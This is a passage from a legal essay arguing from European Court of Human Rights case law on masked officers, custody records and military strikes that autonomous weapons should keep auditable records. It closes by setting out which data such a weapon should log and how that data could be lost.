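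The men won their complaint about the investigation. The European Court of Human Rights repeated that masked officers should have to display a distinctive sign, such as a warrant number, which keeps them anonymous but lets investigators identify and question them later. The judges did not treat the missing numbers as a breach in themselves, partly because it was uncertain whether any officer had injured the two men. But without numbers, the authorities had to pursue the other obvious leads more thoroughly. They could have had independent investigators analyse the original video, questioned more of the riot officers and found the paramedic. They did not do enough of this, so the judges held that the difficulties caused by the missing numbers were "not sufficiently counter-balanced" and that Germany had violated article 3. Each man received 2,000 euros in damages.

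### A tear-gas grenade in Diyarbakır

*Ataykaya v. Turkey* (2014), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a killing by a masked police officer. In March 2006 violent demonstrations broke out in Diyarbakır, in south-eastern Turkey, after fourteen members of the PKK, an illegal Kurdish armed organisation, died in a clash. On 29 March Tarık Ataykaya, a 22-year-old joinery worker who was not taking part, left his workshop and found himself between the demonstrators and the police. A tear-gas grenade hit him in the head, and he died a few minutes later. Witnesses described masked officers kneeling to fire, and one saw a masked officer fire towards Ataykaya while his back was turned, but none of them could identify the officer.

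Investigators could not find the shooter by other means either. The plastic cartridge removed from Ataykaya's head had no markings that could link it to a particular launcher. The police first named three officers who had used launchers, and later put the total at twenty-three. One of the three testified that about 500 police officers and soldiers had used launchers that day. The security forces' records did not mention the death. In 2008 the prosecutor issued a search notice for the unknown shooter, valid until the time limit for prosecution ran out in 2021.

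The judges found it unnecessary to decide in general whether police may wear balaclavas when they confront demonstrators, but in this case the balaclavas had given those responsible immunity from prosecution. The judges repeated the rule on insignia and said it applied all the more because someone had died. They concluded that the authorities had "deliberately created a situation of impunity". They cited no order or testimony showing that anyone had issued the balaclavas for that purpose, and seem to have thought it enough that the authorities had chosen a practice with this effect.

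The judges found that Turkey had violated both the substantive and the procedural duties under the right to life. Everyone agreed that a member of the security forces had fired the grenade, so the government had to show that the shot was absolutely necessary, and it could not. The judges also criticised the lack of specific rules on firing tear-gas grenades.

In Munich, by contrast, nobody had proved that the police caused the injuries, and the missing evidence weakened the victims' case. The same difference could decide cases about autonomous weapons. If wreckage shows which state's drone killed a man, a court that followed *Ataykaya* would expect that state to justify the killing. But if two armies fly the same model over the area, his relatives may never be able to establish which state has to justify it.

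### Where the rule on insignia comes from

Both judgments refer to *Hristovi v. Bulgaria* (2011), which concerned an arrest in February 2004. A family said that masked officers had burst into their flat, beaten the father and shouted death threats at gunpoint in front of a five-year-old girl. The European Court of Human Rights found the beating unproved and could not establish whether anyone had made the threats. It attributed the uncertainty about the threats to the authorities, who had never identified or questioned the officers.

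The judges accepted that the identities of special forces may have to remain confidential. But they held that investigators must at least be able to identify the officers and question them in some suitable form. If a state has to use masked officers for an arrest, the officers should visibly display an anonymous sign, such as a number or letter. Without identification, the judges wrote, a whole category of police officers enjoyed "virtual impunity".

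The European Court of Human Rights decided an earlier case, *Vachkovi v. Bulgaria*, in 2010. A man had died of a gunshot to the head after masked officers of an anti-terrorism squad took part in his arrest in June 1999. The authorities did not identify the officers, which the Court called "a deplorable lack of respect" for the accountability of the police.

### Keeping account of guns and prisoners

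A UN crime-prevention congress in Havana adopted the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* in 1990. They cover police officers and soldiers with police powers. They set out what governments' rules on firearms should contain, though they are not a treaty. The rules should regulate how police forces store and issue firearms, and should make officials accountable for the guns and ammunition they receive. Officers should report every use of a firearm on duty. If someone dies or is seriously injured, the authorities responsible for administrative and judicial review should promptly receive a detailed report.

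The duty to account for weapons applies to every gun a police force issues, including those that nobody ever fires. It therefore supports requiring a state to prepare for an investigation before it knows whether there will be one. The Diyarbakır case shows that a register of weapons may achieve little by itself. The police had twelve launchers listed in the names of twelve officers, but nothing on the cartridge linked it to any one launcher. A register of autonomous weapons would be equally unhelpful if investigators could not tell from the fragments which weapon had exploded.

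The Basic Principles also ask governments to prohibit firearms and ammunition that "cause unwarranted injury or present an unwarranted risk". They thus treat danger to people as the reason for prohibiting a weapon, and address accountability through rules on how police forces issue weapons and report their use. This is more consistent with requiring autonomous weapons to keep records than with prohibiting states from using any whose records might be lost.

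The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter about prisoners. Its *Kurt* judgment (1998) concerned Üzeyir Kurt, a Turkish man held by soldiers and village guards in November 1993. Nobody logged his detention, and there was no official trace of what happened to him afterwards. The judges called this "a most serious failing" because it enabled those responsible to cover their tracks. They wanted a record of the date, time and place of a detention, the prisoner's name, the reasons, and the name of the person who carried it out.

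In *Çakıcı v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that accurate custody records are necessary for a detention to be lawful. Ahmet Çakıcı had been in custody for more than three weeks in late 1993 without appearing in the registers. The registers were also unreliable, according to findings the Court relied on from the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints first. The Commission strongly suspected that officials had not made the entries when the events occurred, and the official responsible for one register indicated that an entry did not necessarily mean the suspect was there. A weapon's log could be just as unreliable if its operators could fill it in or edit it later.

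The custody cases support the third premise more directly than the cases on masks do. A missing custody record makes the detention itself unlawful, and a good investigation afterwards would not make it lawful. If the same rule applied to lethal force, a state could not lawfully use a weapon that kept no record of whom it attacked and why.

But these cases concern the right to liberty, and not all of the Court's reasons apply to killings. A state that detains people takes control of them and must be able to say where they are. A custody record can also save a prisoner, because a judge who learns of the detention in time may be able to stop ill-treatment or a killing. A record of a fatal shot comes too late for the person killed, but it could protect others by revealing a fault before the next attack or by making commanders more careful. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee similarly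 thinks that visible numbers on police uniforms are likely to reduce excessive force.

### What a marker does

In the cases on masks, the judges let states hide their officers' faces but required another way for investigators to identify them. This identification can be anonymous, because the public does not need to know who the officers are. If a state fails to provide it, the judges count the resulting difficulties in the investigation against the state and expect it to work harder to overcome them.

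An autonomous weapon that keeps no records is like a masked officer without an identification number, and most of the evidence in these cases has an equivalent in such a weapon.

| Evidence in the cases | What investigators could learn from it | Counterpart in an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Number on a masked officer's uniform | Whom to question | An identifier linking the attack to one weapon and to the people who configured and launched it |
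| List of officers with grenade launchers | Who could have fired | A register of which weapons were in the area, with which software and settings |
| Mark on a spent cartridge | Which launcher fired it | A serial number on a part that survives the explosion |
| Complete police video | What happened and whether the force was justified | The images the software acted on |
| Custody record | Who detained the prisoner, and why | A record of who authorised the attack and how the software classified the target |

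The judges required only some of this evidence. They called for numbers on masked officers and for custody records, and they criticised Germany for failing to secure the video. They mentioned the unmarked cartridge only as one of the facts in the Diyarbakır case. In the Munich case, they did not consider the video officers independent enough to choose the footage for an investigation of their own squad. By the same reasoning, an army unit should not decide which parts of its weapon's log an investigator receives.

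Under this approach, a court would ask for a recorder on the imaginary border gun that keeps no records, rather than forbid the gun. The cases therefore support the records rule much better than a deployment ban. A ban on autonomous weapons would correspond to a ban on masked officers, which the Court has not imposed. The judges in *Hristovi* had "serious reservations" about sending masked, armed officers into a family home where armed resistance was unlikely, but they did not prohibit it.

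### Whether a log can replace a number

A government could say that the judges imposed the duty to make officers identifiable only because it was so easy to fulfil. A number on a helmet costs almost nothing and does not get in the officer's way, whereas a recorder adds weight and expense to a drone, and its data could help an enemy.

The Zaporizhzhia drone already carried a cheap computer with stored map images, and saving some camera images as well would probably cost little. The need for secrecy does not fully justify keeping no record, because an army could encrypt the log and give investigators the key, just as the solution in *Hristovi* let investigators learn what the public could not. Recovering the data from a drone that explodes behind enemy lines is more expensive. The insignia cases give little guidance on how much a state must spend on recovery, because the question did not arise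 with numbers on uniforms.

A harder objection to answer is that a log, unlike an officer's number, may not identify a person. The Court wants officers to have numbers so that investigators can identify and question them, and it objects to officers going unpunished. Software cannot be punished, so it cannot meaningfully escape punishment.

A log can still identify people if its designers include the right information, as the border gun's full records did. The judges also wanted more than names. They thought the Munich video might show whether the force was justified, and they required custody records to include reasons. Investigators can question an officer but not a weapon, so a weapon's records need to be fuller.

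This reply only partly succeeds. A number on an officer's helmet gives investigators someone to question, but he may lie or say nothing, and the state will still have complied with the rule on insignia. An army could therefore argue that it need only record who launched the weapon and who set its limits. The cases on masks support a duty to make an attack traceable to people. The custody cases better support a duty to record why the software chose a target, though they are further removed from the use of weapons.

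### Rules before anyone is hurt

All these judgments came after someone had complained of a particular injury, death, threat or disappearance. Nobody asked the judges to approve or reject a kind of equipment before the police used it, and none of the cases concerned a killing in combat. The Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, supervises compliance with the Court's judgments. Its *Resolution CM/ResDH(2019)236* (2019) describes the violation in *Hristovi* as a lack of effective investigation, due partly to the failure to identify and question masked officers after the event.

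A state can comply with the rule on insignia only before it deploys its officers, because investigators cannot later identify an officer by a number he was not wearing. The Court first stated the rule in a case about an arrest in Bulgaria and then applied it to crowd control in Turkey and Germany. It treats the rule as a general standard for governments that deploy masked officers, whether or not anyone has complained about them.

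The outcome in Munich nevertheless depended on what the authorities did afterwards, because they could have made up for the missing numbers with video and interviews. If a drone destroys its memory behind enemy lines, there may be no video to secure or squad to question. The judges have not had to decide such a case, but their reasoning suggests that a state would find it very hard to show that it had compensated for the missing evidence. A state that can foresee this has a reason not to use the drone. Concluding that using the drone is unlawful even if no suspicious death follows would require a further argument.

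*Tsaava and Others v. Georgia* (2025) shows how far the European Court of Human Rights has gone in setting rules for weapons. In June 2019, police in Tbilisi fired about 800 kinetic impact projectiles, often called rubber bullets, during a demonstration outside parliament. Only some officers had permission to fire them, and there were records of their use, which should have helped narrow down the suspects. But the officers wore no insignia that investigators could use to identify the shooters. After more than five and a half years, the investigation had not established who injured the protesters and journalists who brought the case.

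The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, found the investigation ineffective. It also listed the minimum rules national law must set for these projectiles. Police may fire them only as a last resort against genuine and imminent threats, and only at particular people. Officers must have proper training and normally give a warning, and they should be under a strict chain of command as far as possible. The judges ruled out projectiles that contain metal and rounds that release several projectiles at once.

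The Court is therefore willing to exclude a type of ammunition in general terms, although it did so in a case about people who had already been hurt. Its reasons were that multiple projectiles are imprecise and metal ones are more likely to cause serious injury. The applicants had also complained that Georgian law did not require identifying marks on crowd-control equipment and on the uniforms of the officers using it. The judges did not include such marks in their list, but the list is only a minimum, so the omission does not show that they rejected the idea. They had already counted the missing insignia among the obstacles to the investigation. But they did not prohibit any ammunition on the ground that investigators could not trace who had fired it, which is the kind of prohibition the strict form of the third premise needs.

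## Whether a duty to try can support a ban

Critics of the argument from investigation can accept that states must investigate suspicious deaths and point out how little this duty demands. A state has to make a reasonable attempt to find out what happened, and it can do so whatever weapon it used. The critics have support in the case law, where the duty is an obligation of means and judges treat it as separate from the ban on arbitrary killing.

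### An obligation of means

An obligation of means requires reasonable steps toward an outcome, whereas an obligation of result requires achieving it. A surgeon has to operate competently but does not promise that the patient will live, while a courier who agrees to deliver a parcel has to deliver it.

The European Court of Human Rights applied this distinction to killings by the police in *Hugh Jordan v. the United Kingdom* (2001). A police officer in Northern Ireland, known as Sergeant A, had shot dead an unarmed man, Pearse Jordan, in 1992. The judges listed the questions that would decide whether the shooting was justified, such as whether Sergeant A shouted a warning and whether Jordan's back was turned. Police officers contradicted civilian witnesses on several of these questions. The judges required only that the authorities seek answers by taking "the reasonable steps available to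 them" to secure evidence, including eyewitness testimony, forensic evidence and, where appropriate, an autopsy.

Critics can argue that the word "available" limits the duty. Suppose a drone's memory burns up with the drone. Investigators interview the launch crew, collect the fragments, look for witnesses and then report that they could not find out why the drone attacked. They have taken every available step, so the state has complied, and it would comply again if the same thing happened in the next hundred strikes. The judges also declined to specify which procedures a state should use to examine killings, and critics can argue that they are even less likely to specify which weapons it should buy.

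### A duty separate from the ban on killing

The second point comes from *Šilih v. Slovenia* (2009), a European Court of Human Rights case about a hospital patient who died a little more than a year before the European Convention took effect in Slovenia in June 1994. His parents blamed a doctor and went to court. Six judges handled their civil case in turn, and it was still unfinished after almost twelve years. The European Court could not rule on the death itself, because the Convention did not yet bind Slovenia when it happened. It had to decide whether it could still rule on the proceedings that followed.

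Panels of the Court had given different answers. In a 2006 decision about events in Russia in 1994, one panel reasoned that if it could not examine the events, it could not say whether they had created a duty to investigate. In *Šilih*, the Grand Chamber rejected that approach and held that the duty to investigate had become "a separate and autonomous duty", detachable from the killing that triggers it.

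If the imaginary border gun without records shot a man who was aiming a rifle at a guard, the killing would therefore be lawful even if the inquiry failed for lack of records. Critics conclude that a poor investigation can hardly make the weapon unlawful if it does not make even the killing unlawful.

The judges in *Šilih* also observed that a death in suspicious circumstances normally triggers the duty. This observation helps critics more than the word "detachable" does, because when a defence ministry orders a drone, nobody has died yet, so there is nothing to investigate and perhaps no duty to breach.

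The separation of the limbs helps critics less than it first appears to. The judges separated them to extend the duty to deaths they could not otherwise have considered, not to limit its consequences. They also recalled that they imply procedural duties in order to make the Convention's rights "practical and effective". And judges cannot always keep the limbs apart. In the Stockwell shooting case, three dissenting judges thought the substantive and procedural issues so intertwined that they could not assess the investigation without considering the killing.

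### The Kunduz airstrike

The European Court of Human Rights' *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) is the best test of what the duty requires in combat. On 3 September 2009 insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base, and the insurgents enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel. An informant alerted the base, and shortly after midnight a surveillance aircraft found the tankers and sent video of several vehicles and many people. The informant said none of them were civilians.

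The aircraft then ran low on fuel and left. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan would send a replacement only if its troops were in contact with the enemy. The German commander, whom the judges call Colonel K., declared that they were, though no contact had taken place in the literal sense. Two American F-15s arrived, and their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but Colonel K. refused. The pilots also recommended heavier bombs, but he chose the smallest available. The F-15s dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1.49 a.m. The dead included two sons, aged 12 and 8, of an Afghan villager named Abdul Hanan.

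Nobody established how many people died. When a team from the base reached the river at 12.34 p.m., it found a few destroyed cars and no bodies, and it came under fire. Local people had removed the dead within hours, and their customs hindered exhumations and DNA tests. German prosecutors had no legal power to investigate in Afghanistan, so they relied on reports by the military police, NATO, the UN and Afghan officials. The federal prosecutor concluded that the bombs had probably killed or injured about fifty people, and that significantly more of them were Taliban than civilians. Yet the German government paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead and to eleven injured people.

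Investigators learned far more about Colonel K.'s decision. They had audio recordings of the radio traffic with the pilots and thermal images from the aircraft, which showed people as dots of heat. The prosecutor questioned Colonel K., the sergeant who had assisted him, and two other soldiers who were in the command centre. He found that Colonel K. had the informant called at least seven times to make sure that no civilians were there. He believed Colonel K.'s statement that he had expected to hit only insurgents, and he closed the case in April 2010. The relevant war crime required an intention to cause excessive harm to civilians, and the prosecutor considered the strike lawful given what Colonel K. knew at the time.

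Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights about this investigation. The prosecutor had not questioned him, the villagers or the pilots. The first team at the river had served under Colonel K., who took part in some of the early interviews. Hanan also argued that an honest belief could protect Colonel K. from punishment but could not settle whether the attack was lawful. He said nobody could weigh the loss of civilian life against the military advantage without knowing how many of the dead were civilians.

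The judges agreed that Colonel K. should have had no part in investigating his own conduct. They also said that the number and status of the victims are normally an essential part of any proper investigation of an incident with many casualties. But they found no violation. A more accurate count did not seem possible after a night attack in an active combat zone, and it would not have affected Colonel K.'s criminal liability, which depended on what he had believed. His involvement could not have spoiled the decisive evidence either, because the authorities had immediately secured recordings that "could not be tampered with".

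*Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021), a commentary on Verfassungsblog, calls the finding of no violation unconvincing. The Berlin human rights organisation ECCHR expressed disappointment with the ruling in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), but called it significant for military operations abroad because Germany had been obliged to investigate.

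Critics of the argument from investigation can rely on *Hanan* because the judges excused a gap that would have been serious in peacetime. The judges wrote that the duty "must be applied realistically" and accepted that combat affects what investigators can do, even when they are civilian prosecutors far from the fighting. A state that lost a drone and its records in battle would cite these passages.

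Supporters can rely on the judges' reasons. The judges excused the uncertainty about the victims because it did not affect the decisive question of what Colonel K. believed, on which the evidence was good. Investigators could question the man who had chosen the target and check his account against recordings he could not alter. The judges concluded that the authorities had established "in a thorough and reliable manner" how the decision was made and how the target was verified.

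Suppose instead that an officer had sent an autonomous drone to attack hijacked tankers and any armed people around them, and that it had killed the same boys without saving any data. Investigators could ask the officer why he chose the area and what he knew about the drone's error rate. They could not find out what the software had classified as a weapon, or whether it had detected anyone's weapon at all. The judges contrasted the Kunduz case with two cases from Iraq, in which it remained unclear who had fired the fatal shots or what the circumstances were. The drone strike would leave similar uncertainty, but a court might be more lenient about it because the Iraqi deaths did not occur during active hostilities.

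### The Stockwell shooting as a contrast

The investigators of the Stockwell shooting had much of what the Germans lacked. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), an independent section of the London police learned of the shooting within an hour and protected the scene. Lawyers for the de Menezes family cross-examined seventy-one witnesses at the inquest. The police admitted the mistake, flew a representative to Brazil to apologise, and later settled the family's claim for damages. A criminal court fined the police force £175,000 and ordered it to pay £385,000 in costs.

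The family therefore complained about the decision to prosecute no individual officer, not about missing evidence. The judges accepted that decision by thirteen votes to four, noting that they had never faulted such a decision after an otherwise adequate investigation. One of the dissenters in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom*, López Guerra (2016), started from the absence of individual responsibility and concluded that the investigation was inadequate.

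The standard was the same in London and Kunduz, but the judges expected much more of investigators in London. Both inquiries established what the person who fired or gave the order believed, and the legal outcome depended mainly on that belief. So neither judgment supports the critics' broadest claim, that an honest inquiry does not breach the duty even if something the state did prevents it from establishing the decisive fact. The Court had found violations in circumstances much closer to that in the cases about masked police officers.

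### Critics who reject a requirement of human judgment

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, rejects the idea that the law of war already requires a human to choose each target. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that the debate about how much human control is necessary distracts from the more important question of whether autonomous weapons can select and attack targets lawfully. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. In his view, the article prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and machines might eventually do it as well as people or better.

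Jensen quotes the opposing view of the International Committee of the Red Cross that the rules require people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgments that depend on context, and that software must allow them to do so. He answers mainly that states disagree, which in his view rules out the claim that a prohibition already exists. He quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who considers the law's focus on humans a product of its history that could change with the times. He also quotes the British government, which wants human control throughout the development and use of a weapon instead of at one critical moment.

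If Jensen is right, supporters of a ban cannot derive one from the rules on precautions. But his argument does not count against requiring records. An army could accept all of it, let software choose the targets and still equip every weapon with a recorder. A machine's analysis is easier to check afterwards if the machine stores its inputs and results.

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, rejects the claim that autonomous weapons leave a gap in accountability. He considers the existing means of holding people and states accountable sufficient. He is responding to the separate argument from criminal responsibility, and a supporter of the argument from investigation could agree with him, because the existing means also depend on evidence. For example, a military court can try a commander for recklessly launching a drone only if somebody can show what the drone did.

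Akkuş discusses the procedural limb directly and takes a position between the two camps, accepting an explainable weapon in place of human presence.

### Making the state explain itself

An alternative to banning weapons that leave no evidence is for courts to make states bear the consequences of the missing evidence. Courts could draw an adverse inference against a state that fails to produce evidence it should have had, or shift the burden of proof so that the state loses unless it justifies the killing.

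The European Court of Human Rights did this in *Salman v. Turkey* (2000). Police in Adana had detained Agit Salman, who seemed to be in good health. He died in custody with a broken breastbone, a bruised chest and a swollen left foot. The government said the excitement of the arrest had caused a heart attack and attempts to revive him had broken the bone. The doctor who performed the autopsy had not taken proper photographs or dissected the injuries, so it was hard to tell how old they were or what had caused them.

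The judges usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but strong inferences can meet that standard. When the authorities alone know most of what happened, as they do after a death in custody, the judges make strong presumptions against the state and may require it to give "a satisfactory and convincing explanation". Turkey gave none, so the judges held it responsible for Salman's death. They found a separate violation because the defective autopsy had undermined the investigation.

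The case shows that missing evidence can affect the substantive limb as well as the procedural one. If judges applied the same rule to the border gun without records, the border force would have to prove that the man with the phone had posed an imminent threat. It would lose because it could not prove this, but it could still keep the gun.

It is uncertain how far judges would take this approach outside prisons. The judges in *Hugh Jordan* gave custody only as an example of events that the authorities alone know about, so other events could qualify. A drone attack might be one if only the drone's operators can receive its data. But the judges also said they could not equate Jordan's shooting with a death in custody. The shooting had happened in public, with many witnesses, and the British courts were still examining it.

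Relatives must also connect the death to the state, and even strong evidence may not be enough. In a case involving VOG-17 grenades, the European Court of Human Rights found only a procedural violation, although the law allowed only state-authorised organisations to use such grenades. Two judges objected that this fact should have led the court to find a substantive violation as well.

Combat also makes it harder to justify presuming that an unexplained death was unlawful. It is reasonable to suspect the police when a healthy prisoner dies in a cell, but many battlefield deaths result from lawful attacks. If a court presumed every unexplained death unlawful, an army might have to pay compensation for killing enemy fighters whose weapons had disappeared before anyone reached the scene. A presumption limited to victims who were apparently civilians would be fairer, though the Kunduz investigators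 could not even establish how many of the dead belonged to that group.

### Liability without fault

Another way to hold states accountable without a ban is to make them liable for harm regardless of fault. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) expects autonomous weapons to sometimes do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, destroying a village or shooting down a passenger jet, even though no person acted intentionally or recklessly. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so no individual would be guilty. Crootof thinks this is right, because criminal law should not punish people who did nothing wilful.

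Critics of autonomous weapons often treat this result as a reason for a ban. Crootof regards a successful ban as unlikely and possibly harmful, and wants to make states pay instead. The model is tort law, under which people who injure others owe them compensation. Modern tort law developed after the Industrial Revolution brought useful but dangerous machines. *War Torts* defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war for which a state is responsible, and argues for strict liability, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault.

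States are already responsible for some of this harm. Magdalena Pacholska, cited by Shany and Shereshevsky, argues that the ordinary rules of state responsibility cover what autonomous weapons do. But under the articles the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). If a drone kills a farmer by mistake and the attack was lawful on the information available, there may be no breach. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) points out that this problem is much older than autonomous weapons, since nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians in war, however many are hurt.

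Strict liability would require much less evidence than a criminal trial. The farmer's family would have to show that he was a civilian and that the drone belonged to a particular state, but not why it misidentified his spade as a rifle. This makes the proposal attractive for weapons that leave little evidence.

Under existing law, a state cannot pay compensation instead of investigating. In *Hugh Jordan*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that a state cannot satisfy the right to life merely by awarding damages. It did not count the family's civil lawsuit as part of the state's investigation, because the lawsuit depended on the family's initiative and would not identify or punish anyone. In *Salman*, the court said that the right to a remedy requires a thorough investigation in addition to any compensation. Crootof presents war torts as a complement to criminal law, so her proposal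 does not necessarily conflict with these rulings.

A rule requiring records would address the lack of evidence directly. Like presumptions and strict liability, it would not require a human to approve each attack.

### Can a state rely on an incapacity it created?

Supporters of the argument from investigation can answer that a state that caused a lack of evidence should not be able to use it as an excuse. A town with a duty to try to put out fires fails in that duty if it sells its fire engines and sends the crew out with buckets, even if the crew does its best.

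The judgment in the *Hugh Jordan* case, which critics quote for the principle that investigators need only try, gives this reply some support. In Northern Ireland, a coroner could not compel a person suspected of causing a death to testify. Sergeant A told the coroner that he would not appear, so the inquest had to rely on records of two police interviews, which were not enough to judge properly whether he was telling the truth. The United Kingdom's own rule had made his testimony unavailable, and the judges listed this among six shortcomings when they found that the country had violated its duty to investigate.

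The European Court of Human Rights has also considered whether a state's institutions make a proper investigation impossible. In the Stockwell case, it confirmed that "institutional deficiencies" can breach the right to life. It cited *Kolevi v. Bulgaria* (2009), in which the centralised structure of the prosecution service had made it practically impossible to investigate the chief prosecutor independently. It then examined the prosecutors' independence, the amount of evidence they required before bringing charges and the courts' power to review their decisions, and found that no comparable deficiency had protected the officers in London.

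Critics can reply that these were defects in the justice system, and that a weapon is not part of that system. They can also point out that nearly every weapon destroys evidence. An artillery shell may leave little of its victims' bodies, and there may be no recording of what the gunners knew about them. If a state could never use a difficulty it had created to excuse a failure to investigate, most of its arsenal would be unlawful.

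The Kunduz case supports the critics on this point. The German prosecutors could not collect evidence in Afghanistan, partly because of the agreement governing the status of foreign troops there. Germany had sent its soldiers under that agreement, so it was partly responsible for the obstacle. The judges accepted this obstacle because the prosecutors had plenty of material from other sources.

These cases suggest only that a state may not excuse a failed investigation by citing an obstacle that it created and could reasonably have avoided, unless other evidence makes up for what was lost. A government would have a poor excuse for missing data if it had left a memory chip out of a drone to save a few dollars, and a better one if the drone had transmitted its data until the enemy jammed the signal.

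### Does trying include preparing to try?

A related reply is that a duty of means includes building the capacity to act. In *Šilih*, the European Court of Human Rights noted that states must set up an effective judicial system for establishing why a patient died and whether medical staff were responsible. Critics are right that a particular investigation starts with a particular death, but this does not mean that a state has nothing to do before then, since it would be too late to begin creating courts after the first death. The UN Human Rights Committee also expects states to create procedures in advance for investigating killings.

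One can accept this and still disagree about what must be in place beforehand. Courts, forensic laboratories and independent prosecutors serve every investigation, whichever weapon a soldier used. Designing a weapon to provide evidence is a more specific measure, and no judgment discussed here requires it. The closest equivalent is the identifying number on a masked officer's uniform.

Even if preparation includes recorders, the duty is still one of means. The state must choose, install and test them with reasonable care, but it need not guarantee that each one will survive. The reply therefore shows that the duty bears on design, but not that it is a duty of result. The argument would need a duty of result to exclude every weapon whose records might be lost.

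### Does investigation protect life?

Supporters may also object that compensation comes too late for the person who died. An investigation comes just as late, so they would have to argue that it protects other people.

Heyns called the certainty of effective accountability an important component of deterrence. Accountability can deter the people who configure and launch software, but not the software itself. After the Stockwell shooting, investigators identified failures in the planning and control of the operation and made detailed recommendations to prevent a repetition. Compensation alone would not have produced those recommendations.

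A weapon could protect life better and still be hard to investigate, which is a problem for supporters of a ban. Suppose that in tests a drone that kept no records wrongly attacked one civilian for every five that human pilots attacked by mistake. If an army had to choose between the two, banning the drone would lead to more deaths. Supporters could not justify those deaths by pointing to better investigations, because the right to life exists mainly to keep people alive.

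A supporter could reasonably ask how anyone knows the drone performs as well in battle as it did in tests. Without records from the field, the army could not count its mistakes or notice if they became more frequent after the enemy changed uniforms. This is a good argument for recording a large share of attacks, but it does not show that every attack must be possible to reconstruct, because an army could estimate the error rate from the drones whose data it received.

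### Which of the three rules survives

The records rule survives the critics' objections. It requires states to take a reasonable step towards making investigations possible, which is what an obligation of means involves. It does not depend on the claim that a failed investigation makes a killing unlawful, and it is compatible with Jensen's view that no human has to choose the target. Armies also have a practical reason to favour it, since secure recordings helped Germany win the Kunduz case. No court has applied the duty to the design of a weapon, so the rule is still an extension of the law, though a small one.

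The duty to investigate is a duty to try, so it can support the audit-or-human rule only in a weaker form. A strict prohibition would make a state's choice of weapon unlawful whenever investigators could not reconstruct each attack, which would require investigations to succeed. The weaker rule would require a state to choose a weapon that investigators can audit, or to have a person decide, unless there is a strong reason not to. Such a reason would be hard to find at a border post or in policing, so the weaker rule would exclude almost the same weapons there as the strict one.

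In combat the state may have a strong reason, for example if jamming blocks both the operator's commands and the drone's data. It would then have to show that it had tried to preserve the evidence by other means, such as protected memory or a second drone that filmed the attack. Otherwise it could not claim to have done what was reasonable. If the attempt failed, the duty to investigate would not make its use of the drone unlawful, although the rules that protect civilians still might.

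A deployment ban does not follow from the duty to investigate. Even an obligation of result would not support one, because a state that deployed the border gun with full records would meet that obligation too.

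## What an auditable weapon must record

To comply with a records rule, engineers have to know which records a weapon must keep and how to prevent their loss. In the earlier example, a commander sends a drone into a marked area for an hour with instructions to attack anyone carrying a weapon, and it attacks a farmer carrying a spade.

### One attack from launch to impact

Before launch, the commander's staff enter the search area, the start and end times, the category of target, the minimum confidence score for an attack (here 85%), and the maximum number of attacks. The ground station should save these settings, the order behind them, and the names of the people who entered and approved them.

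The weapon should also record exactly which version it is running of the software and of the trained model that classifies what the camera sees. A cryptographic hash is safer than a version number, because a technician could load a modified file under the old number. The hash is a short string calculated from the whole file, and changing a single byte produces a different string. The army has to keep the file too, since a hash can only confirm that a file is the right one.

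During the flight, the drone should log its position, the time, the condition of its sensors, every command it receives and every change to its settings. It should also log when the radio link fails and returns. Otherwise investigators cannot tell an operator who did nothing from one whose commands never arrived. The log should also show whether the abort function was working, whether anyone used it, and the last moment a stop command would have taken effect, because an officer who pressed the button a second too late is in a different legal position from one who never looked at the screen.

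When the drone finds people, it should store the images, any other sensor data, and a list of all the candidate targets with their scores, including those it rejected. Suppose the software gave the farmer 88% and a man with a real rifle, standing by a hedge, 79%. If the log held only the chosen target, the software would appear to have misjudged a single object. The full list would show that it had ranked a spade above a rifle in the same field, which is much better evidence of whether the army should have trusted it.

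The scores should cover several seconds before and after the drone selects its target. If the farmer's score was 60% in every image but one, the designers should perhaps have required several high scores in a row. If it fell to 30% when the camera was close enough to show the spade clearly, investigators would want to know why the drone did not break off the attack.

These records would answer most of the five questions an investigator has to ask, though not what the people involved knew or intended.

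### How the records can fail

| Record | How investigators could lose it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Images and other sensor data | The explosion destroys the memory, or new footage overwrites the old | Send key images before impact, and lock the footage from every attack |
| Candidate targets and scores | The designers save only the final target | Save every candidate above a low score |
| Software and model version | Technicians install an update and delete the old model | Archive every model that the army has used, with its hash |
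| Settings and search area | Someone edits them after the attack | Sign them at launch and store a copy elsewhere |
| Commands and communications | Jamming leaves gaps that look like inaction | Log the state of the link at both ends |
| Time stamps | The clock drifts, or the enemy broadcasts false satellite time | Synchronise clocks before launch and number the entries |
| State of the abort function | The log shows that the function existed but not that it worked | Test it before launch, and log each test and the delay on the link |

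One-way drones are the hardest case because they are supposed to explode. Airliner recorders can survive a crash and an hour in a fire, but they weigh several kilograms, more than many small drones can carry. A drone's memory chip sometimes survives anyway, as in Zaporizhzhia, but if the drone comes down behind enemy lines, the enemy will have the chip.

Some safety features make a weapon's records harder to preserve. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, lists self-destruct mechanisms among the ways to keep such weapons under human control. A lost drone that blows itself up in an empty field is less dangerous than one that keeps searching, but the explosion also destroys its log. Designers could reduce this problem by having the drone transmit its log first, or by using one of the draft's alternatives, such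 as a mechanism that only deactivates the weapon.

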